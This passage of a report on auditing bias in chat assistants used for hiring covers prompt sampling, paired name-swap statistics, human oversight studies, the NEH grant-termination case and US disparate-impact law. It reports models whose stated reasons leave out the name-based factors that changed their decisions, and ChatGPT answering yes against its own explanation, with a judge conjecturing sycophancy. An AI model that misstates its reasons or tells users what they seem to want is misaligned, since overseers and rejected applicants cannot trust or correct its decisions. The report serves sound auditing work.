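A third option is to measure the gap between groups under the worst plausible prompt. Someone can always write a prompt that discriminates, such as "reject all the women", so "plausible" needs a limit. One workable limit is the gap that only 5% of prompts in real use exceed. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) recommends testing diverse prompts, partly because a narrow set can miss the worst cases.

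Which of these numbers matters most depends on who is using them. The average suits an employer that wants to know its total effect on applicants, while a rejected applicant cares about the prompt used on their application. A developer whose product has many users may care most about the worst 5% of prompts, since with so many users that is still a large number. *State of What Art?* (2024), an early argument for testing models with many prompts, likewise recommends choosing the summary to fit the evaluator's needs.

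### Finding the bad tail cheaply

Testing every prompt on every résumé soon becomes expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method that tests only a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. It gives each prompt *i* a number *θ<sub>i</sub>* for how favourable it is and each test question *j* a number *β<sub>j</sub>* for how hard it is. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

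*P<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*))).

On a standard knowledge test, this method recovered the spread of accuracy across 100 prompts with about as much testing as running two prompts in full. To choose what to test at each step, the researchers pick one of the prompts with the fewest tests so far and pair it with one of the least-used questions, so every prompt and every question gets roughly equal coverage.

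Auditors could use the same balanced sampling for résumés, as long as they test both versions of a résumé with the same prompt. To measure bias, the prediction model would need another term for how each prompt's effect differs between groups. Polo and colleagues tested accuracy, not bias, and small gaps between groups will probably take more data to estimate.

Picking the worst result from a long list also exaggerates it. Suppose an auditor tests 20 unbiased prompts, and each estimated gap between groups has a standard error (its typical random error) of one point. The largest gap in favour of a given group will be about 1.9 points on average. The auditor should therefore retest the worst-looking prompts on new résumés and report only the retest results.

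Someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the audit prompts. Otherwise, a company could try 20 prompts privately and publish only the most favorable result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant findings.

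### Paired tests and their sample size

For the name-swap part of the audit, the standard test is McNemar's. It uses the two counts introduced earlier: *b*, the pairs in which only the white candidate gets a yes, and *c*, those in which only the Black candidate does. If names made no difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal, like heads and tails. The statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

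where the 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a credible explanation. With *n* standing for the total number of pairs, the same counts give the standard error of the 2.12-point gap:

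standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 0.155 points.

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.82 to 2.43 points. This formula treats the pairs as independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs. To check whether this affected the interval, they repeatedly resampled whole postings instead of single pairs, and got the same result.

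Pairing reduces the number of résumés an audit needs. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for about 91% of candidates. At that rate, using different résumés for the two groups would have given a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, and the researchers would have needed nearly three times as many résumés to match the paired design's precision.

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on how often the two answers differ. If *d* is the share of pairs with different answers and *δ* is the gap to detect, then for an 80% chance of detection

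*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d*/*δ*².

GPT-3.5 Turbo split 5.8% of its pairs, so detecting a gap of one percentage point takes 7.84 × 0.058/0.0001, or about 4,500 pairs. Detecting a gap of half a point takes four times as many. For Llama 3.1 8B, which split 15.2% of its pairs, detecting a one-point gap takes about 12,000. These figures apply to a single prompt.

### Why auditors must sample prompts too

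If the gap differs from one prompt to the next, an auditor who tests one prompt very thoroughly learns a great deal about that prompt and little about the average. Messing treats prompts as a random sample from a larger population, just as pollsters treat the people they interview. In a simplified version of his formula, the variance of the estimated average gap is

Var = *σ*²<sub>prompt</sub>/*V* + *σ*²<sub>pair</sub>/*n*,

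where *V* is the number of prompts, *n* is the total number of résumé pairs, *σ*<sub>prompt</sub> is the standard deviation of the true gap between prompts, and *σ*<sub>pair</sub> is the spread between pairs under one prompt. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Adding résumés shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of two points. With three prompts, this variation alone gives a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.15 points, even if the auditor runs a million résumés. The auditor also would not know the two-point figure in advance, and estimating it from three prompts widens the 95% interval to about five points either side of the estimate.

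The next table shows a fixed total of 4,800 pairs divided among different numbers of prompts, assuming the same two-point spread and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of split answers, which makes *σ*<sub>pair</sub> about 24 points.

| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Standard error (points) | Smallest average gap with an 80% chance of detection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 2.03 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 1.21 | 3.4 |
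| 12 | 400 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| 240 | 20 | 0.37 | 1.0 |

Using 60 prompts instead of one takes no more requests and makes the audit almost five times as sensitive. Adding more prompts after that helps little, because the résumés are by then the main source of error.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested this idea on real answers, though not about hiring. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to respond to 200 stereotypes using 401 prompt templates. From the 641,600 responses, they simulated 10,000 small audits of 200 responses per model and compared each with the average over the 360 templates that gave comparable answers. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.63 percentage points on average. Drawing templates at random reduced the error to 1.86 points, and spreading the responses evenly over 18 types of prompt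 reduced it only slightly further, to 1.75.

Single-template audits also ranked 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for random sampling. An employer relying on such an audit to choose the less biased of two assistants could have picked the wrong one. However, Gan and colleagues gave every type of prompt equal weight, and they say these weights do not reflect how often people use each type.

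More data can even make a single-prompt audit more misleading. Messing compared chatbot answers using several AI judges and several prompts. He also calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. Such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. These did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the overall average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong number.

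We don't know how much the racial gap varies between recruiters' prompts, and the two-point figure above is an assumption. Mild rewording seems to change little. Gaebler and colleagues tried four rewordings on GPT-3.5 and the general pattern held, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect of wording in current models. But Karvonen and Marks saw some models' gaps grow by around ten points when they added an employer's details to the prompt. They found bias in the same direction with Meta, General Motors and Palantir, and describe the interactions between parts of the prompt as unpredictable. Two points could therefore be too low for prompts as varied as real ones.

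Messing recommends a small pilot to measure how much of the variance comes from prompt wording. Auditors should not borrow this figure from another task, because in his results it was under 0.5% for a safety test and 2.7% for a knowledge test. The 2.7% excludes one prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because the model's longer replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. Recruiters often write prompts that don't specify an answer format, so an auditor must read the free-text answers properly instead of treating them as rejections.

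### Where the prompts should come from

Ideally an auditor would draw prompts from logs of actual use. Where no logs exist, the auditor could give recruiters a realistic vacancy and invented applications, and record everything they type, including follow-up questions. This is better than asking them to remember old prompts, though people may write more carefully when they know someone is watching. Language models can also generate many rewordings, but these will mostly vary the phrasing and leave out the odd requests that real users make.

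An audit should weight each prompt by the number of applicants it affects. A prompt that one recruiter uses on 500 applicants should count more toward the average than five prompts used on ten applicants each. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) makes the general point that an audit can overstate or understate the disparity if its queries don't represent the people a model serves.

The sample also needs to cover different decision formats. Messing's method treats prompts as interchangeable only if they set the same task and ask for the same kind of answer. Asking for scores out of ten and asking for the best five applicants are different tasks, so the auditor should estimate disparate impact separately for each and then combine the estimates. Tan and colleagues point out that a fair result looks different in each format. To make the formats comparable, the auditor records whether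 the recruiter's method would have led to an interview for each applicant, using the recruiter's own cut-off for scores and number of interview places for rankings.

### Repeated runs

A chat assistant may give different answers to the same question, so some differences between name-swapped résumés would have occurred without the swap. Auditors can measure this noise by submitting some identical résumés several times and recording how often the answer changes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks, points out that one run per question is not enough to estimate the noise, and uses three runs.

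*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) shows how much it can matter to measure how often a model's judgement changes on repetition alone. The study had models assess call-centre workers and compared this baseline with how often judgements changed after a change of identity.

| Model | Changed with identity | Changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|
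| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Most of DeepSeek-R1's changes may be noise, but without the last column it would look as biased as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gan and colleagues found a similar baseline when they tested wording. Answers differed 10.5% of the time across three versions of a question and 6.3% of the time across three identical requests.

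Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran note that two of the services they used still added randomness, which their equivalence tests did not take into account. A zero temperature can also distort the size of a gap. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for one candidate and 49% for another. Their chances differ by two percentage points at a temperature of 1, but at zero the first candidate always gets a yes and the second always gets a no. An audit of improvised use should therefore keep the product's normal settings.

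However, repeating requests is a poor use of most of the budget. On the knowledge test, Messing found that running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same money according to his pilot results. Repeating perhaps a tenth of the requests is enough to estimate the noise.

### Checking that the audit can find a bias

An audit may find no bias because the model is fair or because the audit cannot detect bias. To help distinguish the two, an auditor can add a bias of known size, called a planted disparity, to the test data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their medical triage rankings and ran their usual analysis.

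| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably found the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. A "no bias found" result in those rankings is therefore only weak evidence against small biases.

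Planting a disparity in the results checks only the statistics. To check the whole process, an auditor could also add a hidden rule to a few prompts, such as deducting a point from candidates with certain names, and see whether the disparity appears in the audit's final results. If it doesn't, the file conversion may have lost the names or the scoring may be wrong.

A further safeguard is the equivalence test, because an ordinary test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small to find one. The auditor concludes that the gap is acceptably small only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin stated in advance. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

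For GPT-5.4 mini, for example, Gao and colleagues measured a gap of −0.14 points, with different answers in 7.4% of pairs. That gives a standard error of about 0.18 points and a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.15, ignoring the small effect of shared job postings. The model passes with a margin of one point but not with a margin of a quarter of a point, even though the gap is not significant on the ordinary test.

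The margin should be smaller for more selective employers. To keep the impact ratio at 0.8 or above, the gap can be at most a fifth of the higher selection rate, which is five percentage points when that rate is 25% and one point when it is 5%. GPT-5.4 mini's result also covers just one prompt. If the gap varied by two points between prompts, a single prompt could not show that the average gap was within one point of zero.

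### Many comparisons, and new versions of the model

An audit covers several groups, decision formats and jobs, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real bias, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the fourteen models in Gao and colleagues' study, the threshold becomes 0.0036, so the slight preferences of Grok 4.1 Fast (*p* = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*p* = 0.041) are no longer significant.

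Vohra and Ravikiran used a less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it declares significant. The auditor sorts the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest, finds the last one for which

*p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*,

and accepts that result and all those before it. With *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, this method accepts the first four, while Bonferroni's accepts only the first. The less strict method suits a first screening, where missing a real disparity may cost more than investigating a false one. Either way, the auditor has to fix the list of comparisons before seeing the data.

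A result also applies only to the model version tested, as the different gaps found in OpenAI's successive models suggest. An auditor can rerun the same prompts and résumés after each update, but small changes are hard to detect because both measurements contain error. With one prompt and the figures used above, detecting a one-point change takes about 9,000 pairs on each version. Because a chat product can change without notice, the auditor should also rerun a smaller set at regular intervals to catch large changes.

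### A complete audit design

The following plan is for an employer whose recruiters use one chat assistant. The numbers come from the calculations above, so they depend on the same assumptions.

1. Before any testing, write down the groups to compare, the main outcome, the equivalence margin and the correction for multiple tests.
2. Collect prompts from logs or a recorded exercise, along with the number of applicants each one affects. Keep the job adverts, saved instructions and follow-up questions.
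3. Run a pilot with about a dozen prompts, to estimate how much the gap varies between prompts and how often identical requests get different answers. Adjust the later numbers to fit.
4. Draw about 60 prompts at random within each main decision format, giving more weight to those that affect more applicants.
5. For the name-swap test, run 80 résumé pairs with each prompt, or 4,800 pairs in total for each format. Rotate the order of the candidates in any list. Submit a tenth of the pairs twice more to measure noise.
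6. For disparate impact, take at least 1,100 real past applicants from each group, with their self-reported race and sex, and run each one through five of the sampled prompts. Give every prompt a similar mix of groups within each job. Keep the self-reported data out of the prompt.
7. Plant disparities of several sizes, including one equal to the margin, and check that the analysis finds them.
8. Report selection rates, gaps and impact ratios with their confidence intervals, for the average prompt, for each type of job and for the worst 5% of prompts. Confirm the worst cases on fresh résumés.
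9. Rerun the main comparisons after each known model update, and a smaller set every few months.

For two groups and a format that judges one applicant at a time, this takes 9,600 requests for the name swaps, 1,920 for the repeats and 11,000 for the real applicants. The total is about 22,500, a little over half the number Vohra and Ravikiran used for their whole study. An auditor could feasibly send that many requests through a programming interface, but not by typing them into a chat window. Because the model can behave differently in the two settings, the auditor should also run a random part of the sample through the chat product and compare the answers.

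Many employers don't have 1,100 past applicants from each group. Several could combine their results, but they would need to be careful about discarding outliers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* explains that methods for combining audits usually discard contributions that differ from the majority, to guard against errors or manipulation. This also excludes honest auditors whose applicants are unusual, which makes the combined sample less representative.

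Even a large audit that follows this plan covers only the prompts the auditor collected. It will miss prompts from recruiters who hide their use of an assistant, and those may be the riskiest. An assistant's memory of past conversations is also hard to reproduce, so the audit may test the product without the history stored in a recruiter's account.

A low impact ratio does not prove that the selection was unjustified, since the groups may differ in qualifications the job requires. The name-swap results help distinguish unjustified selection from a difference in qualifications, but only for the traits the auditor changed. To learn whether rejecting people with career gaps is justified, for instance, someone has to check whether such gaps predict worse job performance.

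An audit of one employer also cannot reveal whether the same people are losing out everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined how far different models share biases. In one experiment, the later stages of training shifted age bias by just 0.075 points on a ten-point scale but made the models' biases more alike. An employer that found a gap that small in its own audit could reasonably call it negligible. However, the study found that correlated biases leave some groups more likely than others to be shut out across the job market.

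## Does the person who makes the final decision correct the model?

An audit like the one above tests the model's recommendations. Employers who use a chat assistant can reply that it only advises and a person decides, so a biased recommendation need not lead to a biased decision. This defence works only if that person sees the evidence about each candidate, has time to read it, notices when the model has treated somebody unfairly, and is free to overrule it.

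Bias is hard for the person making the final decision to notice, because a gap of a point or two between groups does not show in any one shortlist. The model's written reasons may not help either, since Karvonen and Marks found that they left out race and gender even when the applicant's name had changed the decision.

How much a review corrects also depends on how often the reviewer simply goes along with the model. If the reviewer adopts the recommendation a share *f* of the time, and otherwise chooses without any bias, then

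gap in final decisions = *f* × gap in recommendations.

With *f* at 0.9, a ten-point gap shrinks only to nine points. To halve the gap, the reviewer would have to decide independently half of the time, which would use up much of the time the assistant saves. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's independent decisions are unbiased, although the correspondence audits show that human recruiters have biases of their own.

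### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people résumés for 16 high-status and low-status jobs and asked them whom to interview. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, whose names and membership of affinity groups signalled their race. Participants also saw recommendations from a simulated model, so the researchers could set its bias. Some participants saw neutral recommendations, some saw ones about as biased as those of real models in earlier tests, and some saw ones that favoured one race almost exclusively.

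Participants chose each racial group at equal rates when they had no model or a neutral one. With a biased model, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. They followed the recommendations whether these favoured white or non-white candidates. When the bias was severe, their choices were slightly less lopsided than the recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of chat models' leanings on workplace questions, cites the 90% figure and argues that employers should evaluate a model before staff take its advice.

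Participants were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes if they first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and job status. Even participants who considered the model's recommendations poor or unimportant could be swayed by them.

The design probably overstates how readily people would follow the model in some real vacancies. The candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the model without choosing a worse one, whereas a recruiter who sees it recommend someone over a clearly stronger applicant has a reason to object. The participants also had no stake in the hire. But recruiters often choose among similar candidates, and a name is most likely to change the model's answer in those cases.

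Oversight by professionals did not prevent discrimination in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Researchers asked 1,400 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

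People sometimes pay closer attention when the model is weaker. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort and made more accurate assessments than those with the stronger one. If the same holds for chat assistants, people will scrutinize a model less when it is usually right, even in the cases where it is wrong. The experiment predates today's assistants. It also measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra effort would have reduced racial bias.

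### Reviews that stop at the top of the list

Many rejected applicants may get no real review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use automated recruitment tools, and published its findings in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. The evidence employers gave the ICO indicated that the tools were often making decisions, although most of the employers believed the tools only supported them.

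According to the report's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement*, employers typically told hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and pick who went through. Because there were many applications, managers concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to read the low scorers' answers.

The ICO illustrates this with an employer whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person rejects the red candidates, the ICO considers these rejections to be solely automated decisions, for which British law requires extra safeguards.

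The ICO considers a person meaningfully involved only if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Having specialists help design the scoring isn't enough, because they do so long before anybody applies. The regulator accepts a process in which the recruiter reviews every score and every candidate's answers, has other material such as CVs available, and then decides. This involvement must happen for each candidate. Within a single vacancy, the successful applicant may get a proper human assessment while another gets none.

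Lack of time is the obvious obstacle to proper review. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours, or more than twelve 40-hour weeks, to read them all. Employers bought the tools to avoid that work, and the ICO found that speed conflicted with proper review most noticeably when employers were rejecting people.

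Even a careful, unbiased reviewer can correct less when they read only the top of the model's list. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the model shortlists 30 from group A and 20 from group B. If the reviewer then rejects a fifth of the shortlisted applicants from each group, 24 remain from group A and 16 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's shortlist | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
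| Reviewer rejects a fifth of the shortlist | 24 | 16 | 0.67 |
| Reviewer also restores a tenth of the model's rejects | 31 | 24 | 0.77 |

The reviewer in the second row overrules the model ten times, but the impact ratio doesn't change. It improves only when the reviewer also opens the files the model rejected, and even then much of the gap remains.

The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered, and those willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator may well be more careful than most. The exercise was also not an audit, and the ICO looked at processes without checking who was hired. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

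Most of these tools were built for hiring and had dashboards that kept low-scoring applicants visible. A recruiter who asks a chat assistant for the best five of twenty applicants gets five names and no scores for the rest. Few of the employers the ICO examined regularly checked their outcomes for bias, and informal use of a chat assistant usually leaves no record to check.

### One question about more than a thousand grants

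The best-documented case of improvised use comes from a lawsuit over grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and in May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) reconstructs the termination process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

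In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, to take the review further. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

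Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He put their descriptions into ChatGPT with the standard question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then briefly explaining why. The spreadsheet of descriptions had 1,162 rows.

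This prompt made a yes more likely in several ways. The words "at all" set a very low bar. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The limit of 120 characters left room for only about twenty words, too few to weigh reasons for and against. Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, but her suggestion is conjecture, and the vague question alone could explain the answers.

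ChatGPT also received little information, only the short project description from the NEH's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh did not look at the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. When asked, Cavanaugh confirmed that they had not consulted the applications or other outside sources.

The answers included some strange mistakes:

- A whaling museum wanted to build an "inclusive" display around a whale skeleton. ChatGPT judged that this matched DEI principles.
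- An edition of surviving laws from ancient Rome counted as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".
- A grant to restore the oldest building in Albany, New York, counted because it celebrated Dutch colonial architecture.
- For a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, ChatGPT described the project accurately, gave no connection to DEI at all, and still answered yes.

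In the museum's case, an everyday word in the description seems to have been enough for ChatGPT to say yes. A recruiter who asks whether a résumé shows "any sign" of poor commitment could also get a yes because of a single phrase. McMahon picked these examples to make a point, so they do not give an error rate. Fox could have estimated one beforehand by testing descriptions that plainly had nothing to do with DEI and counting how often ChatGPT said yes, but nothing in the opinion suggests that he did.

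Other answers applied the criterion as Fox understood it, and these are closer to the problem in hiring. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 mass killing of Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which the stated reason was simply that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid relying on such traits. He testified that he agreed with the Colfax answer because the film was "focused on a singular race".

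About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists for cancellation and officials spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so they cancelled about 97% of the grants on the two sets of lists. This figure does not measure how often ChatGPT answered yes, because the lists also included grants that the NEH's own staff had rated. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that officials terminated solely because they had classed them as DEI-related.

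### What review took place

The final lists went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who was legally responsible for its grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He read some of them, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

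McDonald later testified that he did not consider several of the flagged grants to be DEI. One of them would have digitised old medical books with movable paper flaps. McDonald said that ChatGPT's output mischaracterised this project as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". A person with relevant knowledge could therefore spot the errors by reading one sentence, but McDonald had no power to act on them.

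The two people who did have that power seem not to have used it to correct ChatGPT. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with its reasoning. The main batch of terminations came on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to move quickly so that government employees could not drag their feet. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", although Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had applied none. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

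An outsider who saw only those letters would have concluded that the head of the agency had made the decision. An employer's records could mislead in the same way if they show that a manager approved each rejection, but not what the manager read beforehand or whether anyone ever disagreed with the assistant.

### Why the court did not accept that ChatGPT was responsible

The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, then adopted the answers without any meaningful check. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. Fox's testimony also weakened the government's position, because he defended some of the classifications as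 correct.

The court held the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by punishing grant holders for their perceived viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, sex, religion and other protected traits as criteria. Finally, DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Because of this last ground, which has nothing to do with AI, the terminations would have been unlawful even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application carefully.

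The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told grant holders to keep applying to have their grants reinstated, because the government must comply with the ruling during the appeal.

### How far the case applies to hiring

The legal result does not transfer directly to a private employer. The case was mainly about viewpoint discrimination under the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not a company choosing its staff. Race and sex mattered as the subjects of projects, regardless of who applied, so a white historian could lose a grant for a book about Black history. The part of the opinion summarised here therefore contains no selection rates by applicants' race, and it cannot show that ChatGPT disadvantages Black or female applicants.

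Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to cancel grants, so they lost nothing when a project was wrongly flagged. Recruiters have some reason to care about losing a good candidate, so they should be more willing to question a rejection, provided they open the file. Errors such as linking Roman law to DEI were also far easier to notice than a small preference for certain names, because nobody can tell from one shortlist that an applicant would have been on it under another name.

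McMahon's reasoning about responsibility is the part most likely to matter to employers, although a court in an employment case would apply different statutes. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chat model has also chosen the tool and written the question, and usually adopts at least part of the answer.

A plaintiff in a hiring case might struggle to prove even that much. The government first disclosed 27 documents to the court, none of which mentioned AI. ChatGPT's role emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Fox had asked ChatGPT the same question each time and kept the answers in a spreadsheet, so the court could read them line by line. A recruiter who words each request differently and deletes the chat leaves no comparable record.

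## Who must audit under United States employment law?

Federal employment law relies almost entirely on liability, which a court decides after a rejected applicant sues. An employer can be liable for a discriminatory shortlist even if no law required anyone to test the method behind it. New York City requires a test in advance, and an employer can breach that duty even if its hiring turns out to be fair. Some states have added notices, record-keeping rules or risk assessments.

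A recruiter might ask a chat assistant for the best five of twenty applicants, using a personal account that the employer knows nothing about.

### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The recruiter was doing the employer's work, so a ban on chatbots in the staff handbook would probably not protect the employer. The legal blog Employment Law Worldview warns that employers cannot use the automation of their tools as an excuse. The judge in the humanities grants case rejected a similar excuse from the government.

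An applicant whom the assistant marked down because of her name might claim disparate treatment, but that requires a discriminatory motive, which a recruiter who trusted the list may not have had. A disparate impact claim needs no proof of motive. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately.

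Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum hostile to the doctrine, describes the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
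3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The first step is the hardest when a recruiter has used a chat assistant. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most of its better jobs went to white people. The Supreme Court held that the workers also had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. Congress later changed other parts of that ruling but kept this requirement. Our recruiter's prompt, which may have been used only once, on twenty people, is harder to identify than a diploma requirement, which is written down and applies to everyone.

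How broadly a court defines the practice can determine whether there is any statistical evidence of a disparity. The earlier example had 500 vacancies, each with ten white and ten Black applicants. If the practice is "shortlisting with a chat assistant", all 10,000 applicants count, and selection rates of 26% for white applicants and 24% for Black applicants would differ by more than two standard errors, enough to be statistically significant. If the practice is the way one recruiter filled 20 vacancies, the same gap is less than half a standard error and is not significant.

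Applicants have two arguments for the broader definition. Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Early in a case against the software company Workday, a court also accepted that using one recommendation system was a common policy even though many employers used it.

Employers would probably cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a single class over pay and promotions. The Court reasoned that local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, and that the women had not shown that the managers used that discretion in a common way. Recruiters who each write their own prompts look a lot like those managers. An employer could add that it never adopted the use of personal accounts as a practice.

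The second step is awkward because the employer would have to explain what a request for "the best five" measured. The assistant's own explanations are unreliable, so they would be poor evidence. A request that listed the job's requirements would be easier to defend.

At the third step, the applicant could propose using the same assistant with names removed, or a fixed prompt based on the job's requirements. If the applicant obtains the résumés, an expert could run both methods on them and compare the selection rates. The expert would also have to show that the alternative picks equally good employees, which usually requires data on job performance.

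### Federal enforcement has largely stopped

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against private employers. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), a 2025 executive order led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop the disparate-impact theory. The law firm Jackson Lewis reported that the EEOC would halt its investigations into disparate-impact claims.

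In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the agency's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. The office answered on 9 June that it was not. It argued mainly that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race, citing *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

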